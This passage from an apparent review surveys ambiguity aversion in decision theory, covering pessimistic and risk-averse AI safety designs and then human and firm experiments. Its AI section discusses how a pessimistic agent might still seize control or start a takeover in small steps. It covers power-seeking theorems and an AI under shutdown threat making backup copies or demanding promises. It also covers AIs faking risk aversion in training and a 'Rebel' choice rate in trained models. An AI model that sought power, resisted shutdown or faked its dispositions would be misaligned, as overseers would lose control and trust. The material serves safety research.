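The 2026 objective rewards an agent for seeking out ambiguity it can resolve and penalises it for risk. For example, an agent might face one coin that is certainly fair and another that has either two heads or two tails. The next toss of either coin carries one bit of surprise. With $\lambda=0.5$, the fair coin scores −0.5, because its tosses are pure noise, and the trick coin scores 1, because a single toss reveals what it is. A max-min agent that has to bet on heads would instead choose the fair coin.

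Furutanpey and Dustdar tested an approximation of this objective, which they call PRIME, in small versions of the maze and the butterfly field. They ran every learning agent 15 times. The table also includes RND, a standard curiosity method that rewards an agent for reaching states it can't yet predict well. The last column gives each agent's highest success rate during training.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak rate of reaching the maze exit |
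|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, an older method. PRIME's success in the maze didn't last, and by the end of training it reached the exit only 4% of the time, as one would expect of an agent with nothing left to learn there.

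PRIME caught butterflies mainly because its count of familiar situations included the number of butterflies left, so each catch created a situation it counted as new. An agent that seeks novelty and an agent that avoids surprise can both remove the moving objects around them, so this behaviour doesn't establish that an agent is averse to variation, let alone to ambiguity.

### Stable surroundings made of people

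In an office, much of what varies is what people do. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated a controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. Each day the controller sees the utility's prices and sets its own, and the workers move their energy use to cheaper hours. The controller's task is to lower the building's bill. The researchers added SMiRL's reward to that task:

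$$r=r_{\text{energy}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{SMiRL}}$$

The states are the workers' energy use in each hour of the day, so the extra term rewards the controller when people use energy much as they did on earlier days. Arnold and colleagues describe the aim as adjusting people's habits within a stable system, so that they don't have to make sense of an unstable one.

With $\alpha=0.12$, the controller settled on a good policy after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for the same controller without the extra term. Both ended with equally low bills, but energy use varied less with the extra term, during training and at the end. Each step is a day, so even the faster controller needed about 137 simulated years, which is why the researchers wanted to train it in simulation before trying it in a real office.

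The benefit depended on the extra term's weight. At 0.01 the term made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller did worse than without it, possibly because avoiding surprise kept it from exploring. At the best weight, the workers used almost no energy in the most expensive hours but concentrated their use just before them. This helped lower the building's bill and earn the reward for regularity, but the sharp new peak could harm the grid if many buildings did the same. Neither part of the controller's reward covered the grid, so it had no incentive to prevent the peak.

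The comparison shows that a reward for regularity can lead a controller to make others' behaviour more uniform, somewhat as firms do when they regularise their markets. But the workers were programs with a fixed tendency to shift their energy use when prices rose. Real workers might ignore the prices or tire of responding to them, which would make the controller less able to steady their habits.

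## Pessimistic and risk-averse designs for safe AI: proofs and tests

The office controller's reward left out the grid, and designers of more capable systems can't list in advance everything an AI should avoid. Some researchers therefore want to build agents that treat any unprecedented event as a possible disaster.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent around the max-min objective. It starts with a large collection of world-models, each predicting the observations and reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that follow any course of action. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. To form its uncertainty set, it adds models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a parameter $\beta$. It then picks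 the plan whose worst case across these models is best.

Suppose the delivery robot has never operated the drawbridge and considers three models. The table gives the value of two plans under each:

| World-model | Probability | Keep to the usual route | Take over the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: nothing changes | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Closure: the usual road is about to close | 17% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
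| Fatal controls: as Normal, but the robot earns nothing ever again once it touches the controls | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.95$, the set contains only Normal and Closure, which together have a probability of 97%. The worst case is 0.1 on the usual route and 0.3 at the controls, so the robot takes over the bridge. With $\beta=0.99$, the set also includes Fatal controls, which lowers the worst case of taking over to 0, so the robot prefers its usual route. A robot that averaged over the models would also prefer the usual route, by 0.43 to 0.37. In this example, the robot takes control if it is mildly pessimistic, but not if it is neutral or strongly pessimistic.

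Experience on the usual route can't favour Normal over Fatal controls, because the two make the same predictions until the robot touches the controls. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses this fact. For any event $E$ that has never happened, they construct a copy of the true world-model in which rewards fall to 0 forever once $E$ happens. If the copy has prior probability $w_E$, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

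$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is 1 in 10,000, keeping this bound below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.999999. More complicated events tend to have less probable copies, so they require an even higher $\beta$. The same reasoning shows that, with high probability, causing $E$ doesn't help the agent achieve anything else, because the agent's worst-case value after $E$ is 0.

The designers don't have to describe $E$ or recognise it, but the agent's collection must contain the true world-model and the copy for $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains the copies by including every model that runs within a chosen limit on time and memory. The theorem doesn't cover events that take more computation to detect than this limit allows.

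### Why a mentor does the exploring

Pessimism alone would leave the agent stuck, like the clinic's program that never retried the experimental treatment. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy that people already trust, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model, weighted by the models' current probabilities, and a model of how the mentor behaves. It then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

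In the example with $\beta=0.99$, the robot's best plan earns 0.1 under the worst model. If the mentor would earn 0.5 under the model the robot has drawn at random, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot defers one time in five. The comparison favours the mentor because the robot judges its own plan by the worst model and the mentor's by a randomly drawn one. This reason to learn, like the bonuses and forecasts in earlier designs, comes from a rule that the designers added to the max-min objective.

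Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Neither result limits how long this takes. The agent can surpass its mentor in at least some cases. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

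The agent doesn't explore by itself because of a result about agents that do, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In any world a computer could simulate, an asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. It can't tell from past data whether some neglected course of action now leads to near-perfect rewards, so it has to keep trying everything. If each risky action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them.

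The theorem shows that, if the world doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, any event you can name will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake.

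An agent that lets a mentor explore takes only the risks that the mentor would take. Cohen and colleagues also built an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to defer to its mentor the more it expects to learn. In a simple simulated world where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

Deferring solves the problem of exploration, but the agent may still accomplish little. Cohen (2020), in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. It might never do much better than a human. The calculations are also far too slow for any realistic task, and faster approximations might lose the guarantees. Rohin Shah replied that it is unclear whether any method that ignores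 what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other techniques.

In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen sketched a version closer to practical machine learning. An adversary learns a world-model that predicts the lowest rewards it can while still fitting the data almost as well as the best model, and the agent trains inside that world-model. If the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, the agent can't act. Cohen calls this a "graceful failure" compared with a catastrophe, but that is true only where doing nothing is safe. The grid operator in a wildfire, for example, can't safely leave every line switched on. Cohen also suggests limiting pessimism to certain questions, such as whether the agent is lying. This resembles the infra-Bayesian practice of assuming the worst only within each hypothesis.

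### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution without the max-min objective. Their agent has a single prior and maximises expected reward. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of $-L$ for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent is reluctant to try anything new because it expects little improvement and considers a reward of $-L$ possible.

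Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on. Even if everything else goes perfectly, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\times 1-p\,L=1-(L+1)\,p$$

A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value is $-1$ or lower. A 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger this when $L=999$, and a 2-in-a-million chance is enough when $L=999{,}999$.

The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can generate and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs behave like the familiar world until a certain condition holds and then pay $-L$ forever. A condition that is simple to describe needs only a short program, so the agent's predicted value drops sharply when a simple condition holds for the first time. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

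$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that the designers need. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't get weaker when the true environment is complicated.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random to learn. It does so with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and each handover lasts for a period that slowly lengthens as $t$ grows. The paper proves that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than $T^{2/3}$ over the first $T$ steps. The earlier design had a single mentor and no such bound. Learning from mentors still takes a lot of their time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mentor is in charge for about 19% of the steps around the millionth step and about 3% around the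 billionth.

Raising $L$ makes the agent safer but also raises the bound on how often it hands control to a mentor for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen note other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

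The agent has a single prior, so it is neutral towards ambiguity in the sense used here, although the paper describes its caution as a response to Knightian uncertainty. It avoids the unfamiliar because its prior links novelty with enormous losses. Respect for precedent is therefore not a reliable sign of ambiguity aversion.

### When a pessimist would still take control

In the bridge example, only the Fatal controls model keeps the pessimistic robot from taking over. It predicts that taking control yields a reward of 0, the lowest on the scale, so control can't look better than even a terrible status quo. Without that model, the robot compares two ordinary worst cases, and the threatened road closure is enough to make it take over. In the five-option example, untried control also lost its appeal once the agent could no longer rule out a bad result.

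If the status quo is so bad that every plan has a worst-case value of 0, Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to the mentor instead of looking for the least bad option. The mentor then decides whether to take control. The guarantee then limits what the agent does on its own initiative, and the agent's safety in an emergency depends on the mentor's judgement.

The mentor's past behaviour matters as well. If the mentor regularly operates the bridge, doing so is no longer unprecedented, and the robot may take over whenever its worst case favours that. A single precedent doesn't remove all protection, because "someone operates the bridge for the second time" is a new event with its own fatal copy, though a more complicated one. Ebtekar and Cohen's result shows how the protection wears off. Their agent's own policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

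$$n\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If the right side is 100, the policy can't cause any of the first nine occurrences, but it may cause the tenth.

Precedent can even count against doing nothing. If the mentor has always raised the bridge for fireboats, failing to raise it for one would be unprecedented. Another difficulty is that the agent could move towards $E$ in small steps. Cohen points out in a forum post that taking an action that will probably lead to $E$ later is itself an event, so the theorem may cover it. But recognising such an action may take more computation than the limit allows, in which case the agent could start a takeover without violating the theorem.

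Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an agent thinks its rewards may reflect either how satisfied its operators are or which keys someone presses on a computer in Oxford. If it gives enough weight to the keyboard explanation, it would take over the world, if it could, to make sure the right keys are pressed. A pessimistic agent with both explanations in its set expects little reward from a takeover, because the operators would be dissatisfied.

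The argument depends on which other models the set contains. Suppose one of them predicts that the operators will permanently cut the agent's reward to 0 unless it seizes the keyboard. Leaving the operators in charge then has the worse worst case, so the agent seizes the keyboard, unless the set also includes a model in which doing so is just as bad. Cohen and Hutter themselves hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

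### Robustness as a reason to seek power

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that power is useful because plans go wrong. If a bus to the airport breaks down, a passenger with money for a taxi can still catch the flight. On this view, capable agents will converge on plans that are "robust to an uncooperative world" rather than on particular possessions such as money or influence.

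A max-min agent would favour such plans, but an ambiguity-neutral agent would also want the taxi money, so the argument doesn't show that ambiguity aversion adds to the demand for power.

Levinstein and Rushing distinguish this ability to reach a goal whatever happens from control over resources that people need, such as money, energy and the decisions of others. An investor can protect herself by holding many shares without controlling any company. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi could seize every chip factory, but supporting an economy that keeps producing better chips might be safer. Levinstein and Rushing think taking over could be among an AI's best plans if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material people also need. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

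When an agent's survival is threatened, the status quo has a bad worst case. A max-min agent that considers a shutdown possible judges cooperation by that outcome, however unlikely, and seeks protection if it knows a reliable way to get it. It could take over, but it could also protect itself with a backup copy or a binding promise from its operators.

### Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goal

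Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks when we can predict that an agent will seek power without knowing anything about its goals. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more.

Tarsney then gives an agent random goals, without favouring any outcome in advance. If the agent maximises expected utility, it is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the weaker one. If the more powerful position extends the agent's choice of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a risk of a bad outcome to get there if that risk is small enough.

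Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain, than in the second, where it has a 92% chance of avoiding it. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance of getting it is 25% rather than 11%.

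Agents' behavior is easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do well whatever its goals were, so most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do well without it or the attempt had severe downsides.

Tarsney's agents know the probabilities, but part of his reasoning also applies to a max-min agent that can commit to a plan. Extra options never lower the best worst case it can secure, because it can ignore them. Near-absolute power would guarantee the agent something close to its best outcome, and it values any alternative with unknown odds less than an ambiguity-neutral agent would. But if it doesn't know its chance of winning that power, it plans for the lowest plausible chance. Ambiguity aversion can therefore make an agent value secure power more and still be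 less willing to gamble on getting it.

### Does the theorem on retargetable agents cover max-min choosers?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the prediction beyond agents that maximise expected utility. They illustrate this with an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills the player if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A player who picks the most valuable ending chooses the ghost in two of them and survives in the other four.

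Their theorem generalises this count. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters, such as these values, turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same result, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as the first. The condition holds for many decision rules, including choosing at random, but not for one that always picks the same option. The theorem counts possible goals and doesn't predict which ones developers will give an AI.

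Max-min choosers sometimes meet the condition. Suppose the delivery robot can stay put, which leads to one known outcome, or take over the bridge, which leads to one of two others. There are again six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table shows how often each of two robots takes over. When the averaging robot can't choose between the two bridge outcomes, it treats them as equally likely.

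| What taking over allows | Averaging robot takes over | Max-min robot takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks either outcome | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The robot gets one of them, with unknown odds | 2 of 6, plus 2 ties | 2 of 6 |

When control is reliable, the max-min robot is retargetable towards taking control, and the theorem applies to it as it does to any maximiser. When the results of control are ambiguous, by the same definition it is retargetable towards staying put, and it stays put for twice as many goals as it takes control for. The averaging robot is evenly split between the two, so ambiguity aversion accounts for the difference.

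Cohen and Hutter's agent is even harder to retarget. With a high enough $\beta$, its set of models almost certainly includes one in which an unprecedented event ends all reward, whatever values the designers assign to other outcomes. Rearranging those values therefore doesn't make the agent cause the event, and in this respect it resembles the rule that always picks the same option.

### Paying a risk-averse AI to cooperate

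In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose a different safeguard, which is to train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. The aim is for AIs to prefer a modest salary to a gamble on everything, even if they turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. If such an AI instead wanted as many resources as possible on average and had a 50% chance of taking over, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

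They recommend a utility function of the form

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets its risk aversion. However large $w$ becomes, utility never exceeds 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, and it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It then cooperates if

$$0.51\,\big(1-e^{-0.01x}\big)\ >\ 0.5$$

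which requires an offer $x$ of about \$394, or roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would need about \$3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill still consider affordable for a very capable system. Too much risk aversion causes other problems. An extremely risk-averse AI might steal \$10 with a 99% chance of success rather than work for a larger but less certain payment.

The proposal concerns risk, not ambiguity. The AI in the example has a single probability for each event and dislikes gambling with its wealth. If it were also averse to ambiguity, the effect would depend on which probability it was unsure of. The table compares a risk-averse AI that uses the middle of each range with an equally risk-averse one that plans for the worst:

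| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Offer needed by the averaging AI | Offer needed by the worst-case AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | \$394 | \$394 |
| 20% to 80% | 51% | \$394 | \$50 |
| 50% | 30% to 90% | \$180 | No offer is enough |

If an ambiguity-averse AI doesn't know how well a takeover would go, it will accept less in return for cooperating. If it doesn't know whether people keep their promises, the same aversion can make it rebel when an AI that averages over the possibilities would have cooperated. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that companies pay their AIs reliably and build a public record of doing so, which would matter even more to an AI that plans for the worst.

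Even without ambiguity, the proposal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might not meet this condition. They hope that payment would lead earlier, weaker systems to reveal their true goals and help with safety research. Critics reply that the scheme may just delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed.

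Another objection is that an AI may have to take risks with resources to be useful, for example when it runs a company. Thornley and MacAskill answer that it would be risk-averse only about its own wealth. Hedge funds, for instance, pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. Critics also doubt that payment can buy good work that nobody knows how to check, such as research on AI safety. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying later, once people can judge the work. In the example, the AI would accept a promise of about \$633 in five years. Other critics worry that an AI might fake risk aversion during training, or that outsiders could hire it away just as cheaply. Thornley and MacAskill think outsiders' offers would be less credible, partly because any offer might be a test.

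### Training risk aversion with small bets

Developers can afford to train an AI on small gambles, but the safeguard matters when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to make risk-averse choices between gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then offered it gambles with astronomically large prizes. They call the safer gamble "Cooperate" and the riskier one, which has a higher expected payoff, "Rebel".

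| Training method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |

The model faced the same kind of choice before and after training, so the increase is good evidence that training on small bets changed how it chooses between much larger ones. The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in Gemma and Llama models. A reward model that they trained separately scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, although scoring an answer is easier than producing one.

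Even with the best methods, the model still chose "Rebel" about 30% of the time. At that rate, an AI making ten such choices independently would cooperate in all ten less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. Research on risk-averse agents has continued, for example in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

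The model also had no real resources at stake and could not act on its surroundings. The gambles had stated probabilities, so they could not show how it would treat unknown odds.

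## People and organisations: laboratory experiments and field studies

Researchers can test how people treat unknown odds by hiding the contents of a bag and asking them to bet on what is inside. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 experiments based on Ellsberg's problems and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the participants counted as ambiguity averse.

Some of those participants may have avoided the ambiguous bet only out of suspicion. In a typical experiment, someone else knows what the urn holds, and it is sensible to avoid betting against a better-informed person. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed this imbalance while leaving the odds unknown, and participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. How much people avoid unknown odds therefore depends partly on whether someone else might know them.

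### Passing up a chance to learn

In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) had students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands fill the bags themselves so that they would not suspect the experimenters of rigging them. One bag held five red and five black chips. To fill the other, each student put on a blindfold and took ten chips from a box of 50 red and 50 black. The student then bet on the colour of a chip drawn from one of the bags and won €10 for a correct guess.

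With a single bet, both bags offer an even chance. In another version, students picked a bag and bet twice, putting the first chip back before the second draw. The first chip from the unknown bag is a clue to what the bag holds. The second draw has a one-in-ten chance of being the same chip, and otherwise the odds are about even. A student who bets on the colour she has just seen therefore wins 54.5% of the time. With only four chips in the bag, the clue is stronger because the chance of redrawing the same chip rises to one in four.

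The researchers also ran a version with €5 prizes in which the unknown bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, so a single draw revealed the colour of both.

| Task | People | Expected winnings, known bag | Expected winnings, unknown bag | Chose unknown bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, ten chips | 31 | €5 | €5 | 23% |
| Two bets, ten chips | 33 | €10 | €10.45 | 39% |
| Two bets, four chips | 35 | €10 | €11.20 | 29% |
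| Two bets, marbles all one colour | 32 | €5 | €7.50 | 75% |
| Two bets, four chips (same 32 people) | 32 | €10 | €11.20 | 31% |

Trautmann and Zeckhauser conclude that most people overlook what they could learn from an uncertain option. The larger reward for learning in the four-chip version didn't attract more students, and most of those who had picked the one-colour bag went back to the known bag when the clue was only partial. Of the 23 students in the first experiment who bet twice on the unknown bag, nine misread the clue and bet against the evidence, switching colour after a win or keeping it after a loss.

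A max-min bettor would behave in much the same way without overlooking anything. Suppose she thinks the ten-chip or four-chip bag could hold any mix. If she bets on red first and black second, she wins once on average whatever the mix, so the unknown bag guarantees her an expected €10. She can't guarantee more, because the mix might be even, and then the first chip reveals nothing useful. The known bag also gives her an expected €10, so even a slight extra reluctance to bet on the unknown bag would lead her to choose the known one.

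The one-colour bag can't hold an even mix. If she tosses a coin for her first bet and then bets on the colour she saw, she can expect €7.50 whichever colour the bag holds. This is the exception for uncertainty sets with gaps, where information has value even to a max-min agent. The jump from about 30% to 75% fits this exception, but it could also have happened because people found the one-colour task easier to understand.

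Another experiment came closer to showing how people reasoned. All 47 participants had to draw one chip from each ten-chip bag before choosing a bag for a single €10 bet. Even with this free clue, only 36% chose the unknown bag. Thirty-five people correctly predicted that the unknown bag held more chips of the colour they had drawn, yet 23 of them still bet on the known bag. Some reasoned from the worst case, which makes a single draw look almost worthless. They explained that drawing one red chip proved only that the unknown bag held at least one, while the known bag certainly held five.

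The students in these experiments knew what was in the box, so they could in principle have calculated the odds. An agent averse only to ambiguity would have done so and picked the unknown bag whenever it offered a chance to learn. The results therefore show how people treat odds that are hard to work out rather than strictly unknown, and may be a better guide to everyday decisions than to the formal theory.

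Trautmann and Zeckhauser have also presented an everyday version of the problem to many audiences. A commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes on average. She has tried another route three times, and it took 28, 31 and 34 minutes. She expects to commute for years, so a few more tries could save her time on many later trips if the other route proves faster. Most people miss this and, like the delivery robot, keep to the usual route.

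### Buying information

People behave differently when no option has known odds. In a further experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser, 43 participants faced only a bag of four marbles with an unknown mix of colours. They could bet on a colour for a prize of €20, or see one marble first and bet for a smaller prize. Seeing a marble raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 62%, so somebody who cares only about average winnings should choose to see one if the smaller prize is at least €16.20.

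On average, the participants would have accepted a prize of €14.08. Fifteen would have accepted less than €14, and only eight wanted more than €18. People who had passed up free learning to bet on a known bag were now, as a group, giving up too much prize money for the chance to learn. But risk aversion would also lead people to accept a smaller prize for a better chance of winning. Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that the method for eliciting these prices may have confused people. More than a third of the participants planned to use the marble wrongly, by ignoring its colour or betting against it.

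Anderson (2012) found the same pair of errors in bandit problems, where people choose repeatedly between options and learn how good each one is only by trying it. Participants faced six problems with two options each. For each problem he elicited a Gittins index, the sure payment per round that a person would value as much as being able to keep trying an uncertain option. He also asked what they would pay to be told an option's true average. Participants gave indexes that were too low and were willing to pay too much for the information.

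Ambiguity aversion can explain why people undervalued the information they would gain from trying an uncertain option but overvalued being told its true average. Trying the option means accepting unknown odds while learning, whereas being told the average removes that uncertainty immediately. People who failed to see the value of information would have undervalued it both times. In his doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) reported that risk aversion and a bias towards immediate rewards did not fit the results either.

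The thesis also contains evidence that ambiguity aversion doesn't fully explain the errors. They changed with the number of rounds, but not when Anderson slightly varied how good and how spread out the possible averages were. Ambiguity aversion alone would have made them change in both cases. He concluded that people were probably averse to ambiguity but also used mental shortcuts for a calculation that is very hard to do exactly.

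Georgalos and Hey (2019), in *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, tested Epstein and Ji's theory of optimal stopping, in which moderate ambiguity aversion prolongs learning and strong aversion prevents it. At the University of York, 114 people played 20 rounds each with two bags of tokens. One bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The other was split 65 to 35 in some groups and 80 to 20 in others, but players didn't know which colour was more common. Before betting for £10, they could pay 2 or 4 pence a second to watch a noisy signal of the more common colour for up to a minute.

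Players bought information in 64% of rounds. When they didn't, they bet on the known bag about three-quarters of the time. Fourteen people, or 12%, rarely bought information and mostly bet on the known bag, and Georgalos and Hey classified them as extremely ambiguity averse. Some other results contradict the theory:

- In 14% of the rounds in which players bought information, they went back to the known bag afterwards, which the theory says they should never do.
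- With the weaker lean, doubling the price of information lengthened the average watch from 10 seconds to 15, when it should have shortened it.

Georgalos and Hey inferred each person's ambiguity aversion from how much information that person bought, so they had no separate measure to check whether the averse people were the ones who stayed put. The computer also picked the direction of the lean at random, so a player who took this to mean even odds faced risk rather than ambiguity.

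### Paying for control

These participants could learn about a bag's contents but not change them. Experiments on control usually give people only a little of it, such as a say in who performs a random draw. In part of an investment experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2010), participants chose whether they or the experimenter would roll the die that decided their return. People preferred to roll it themselves, but the preference disappeared once they had to pay for it, even though they were willing to pay for less ambiguity.

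Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, object that the die experiment does not account for people's beliefs. Someone might want to roll the die because she mistakenly thinks she rolls luckier numbers, or because she likes having control even though she knows the odds are equal. To distinguish these motives, Owens and colleagues first asked people what they believed.

Each participant at the University of Delaware had a partner with a different quiz. Participants previewed every logic question in both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer it correctly. They then made ten choices between two assets. One paid \$20 if the participant later answered a particular question from their own quiz correctly, and the other paid \$20 if the partner did so for a question from the partner's quiz. The screen showed participants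 their own estimates for both questions.

People bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% if they had always picked the asset they considered more likely to pay. The difference was larger when their estimates of the two assets' chances of paying were within ten percentage points of each other. In those cases they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% if they had followed their estimates. On average, people gave up between \$0.62 and \$1.19 in expected winnings to depend on their own answer, or 8% to 15% of what they earned from the assets. A minority accounted for most of this. By the stricter of two methods, 18 of 69 people paid for control, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither.

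A participant knows more about her own abilities than about her partner's, so ambiguity aversion could also lead her to prefer betting on herself. Owens and colleagues therefore varied what people knew about their partners. The table shows the excess share of bets on oneself, in percentage points, and the average amount each person gave up under the stricter and the looser method.

| What participants knew besides the question | Excess bets on oneself | Amount given up, stricter | Amount given up, looser |
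|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | \$0.37 | \$0.82 |
| How confident the partner was | 5.8 | \$0.43 | \$1.37 |
| Also the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly | 0.4 | \$1.16 | \$1.55 |

The average amount people gave up for control rose with how much they knew about their partners. It should have fallen if control were only a way to escape ambiguity. But the excess share of bets people placed on themselves almost vanished in the group that knew most. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few people in that group who repeatedly bet on partners they had rated as less likely to succeed. They conclude that the desire for control is distinct from ambiguity aversion.

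The experiment makes it unlikely that ambiguity explains the whole premium. It cannot rule out that ambiguity explains part of it, because each of the three groups had only 26 to 33 people and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The experimenters also did not measure how ambiguity averse each participant was.

In a fourth group, 22 people chose without first estimating any chances, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the numbers on the screen made the other groups reluctant to pay for control so openly. The premium may be larger outside the laboratory, where nobody displays the odds.

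Control can also make people more cautious. *Prediction- and Control-Based Strategies in Entrepreneurship* reports an experiment on ambiguous bets in which some people estimated the unknowns by sampling and others acted to shape them. Compared with those who had sampled, the people who had used control were more likely to accept the bet after a favourable outcome and less likely to accept it after an unfavourable one. They may have taken a bad result as a sign that their control didn't work, and the five-option example showed how quickly such doubts make control unattractive.

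### Firms that arrange their surroundings

Companies have more ways to change their surroundings than participants in laboratory experiments do. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms avoid uncertainty rather than forecast it. Managers deal with problems as they come up instead of planning for a distant future. They also get suppliers, customers and rivals to behave predictably through long-term contracts, customary prices and industry conventions. Cyert and March called the result a negotiated environment.

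Most of this is standardisation rather than control. A pricing convention makes rivals' prices easier for a firm to predict, but doesn't let the firm set them. A firm that buys its supplier does gain control.

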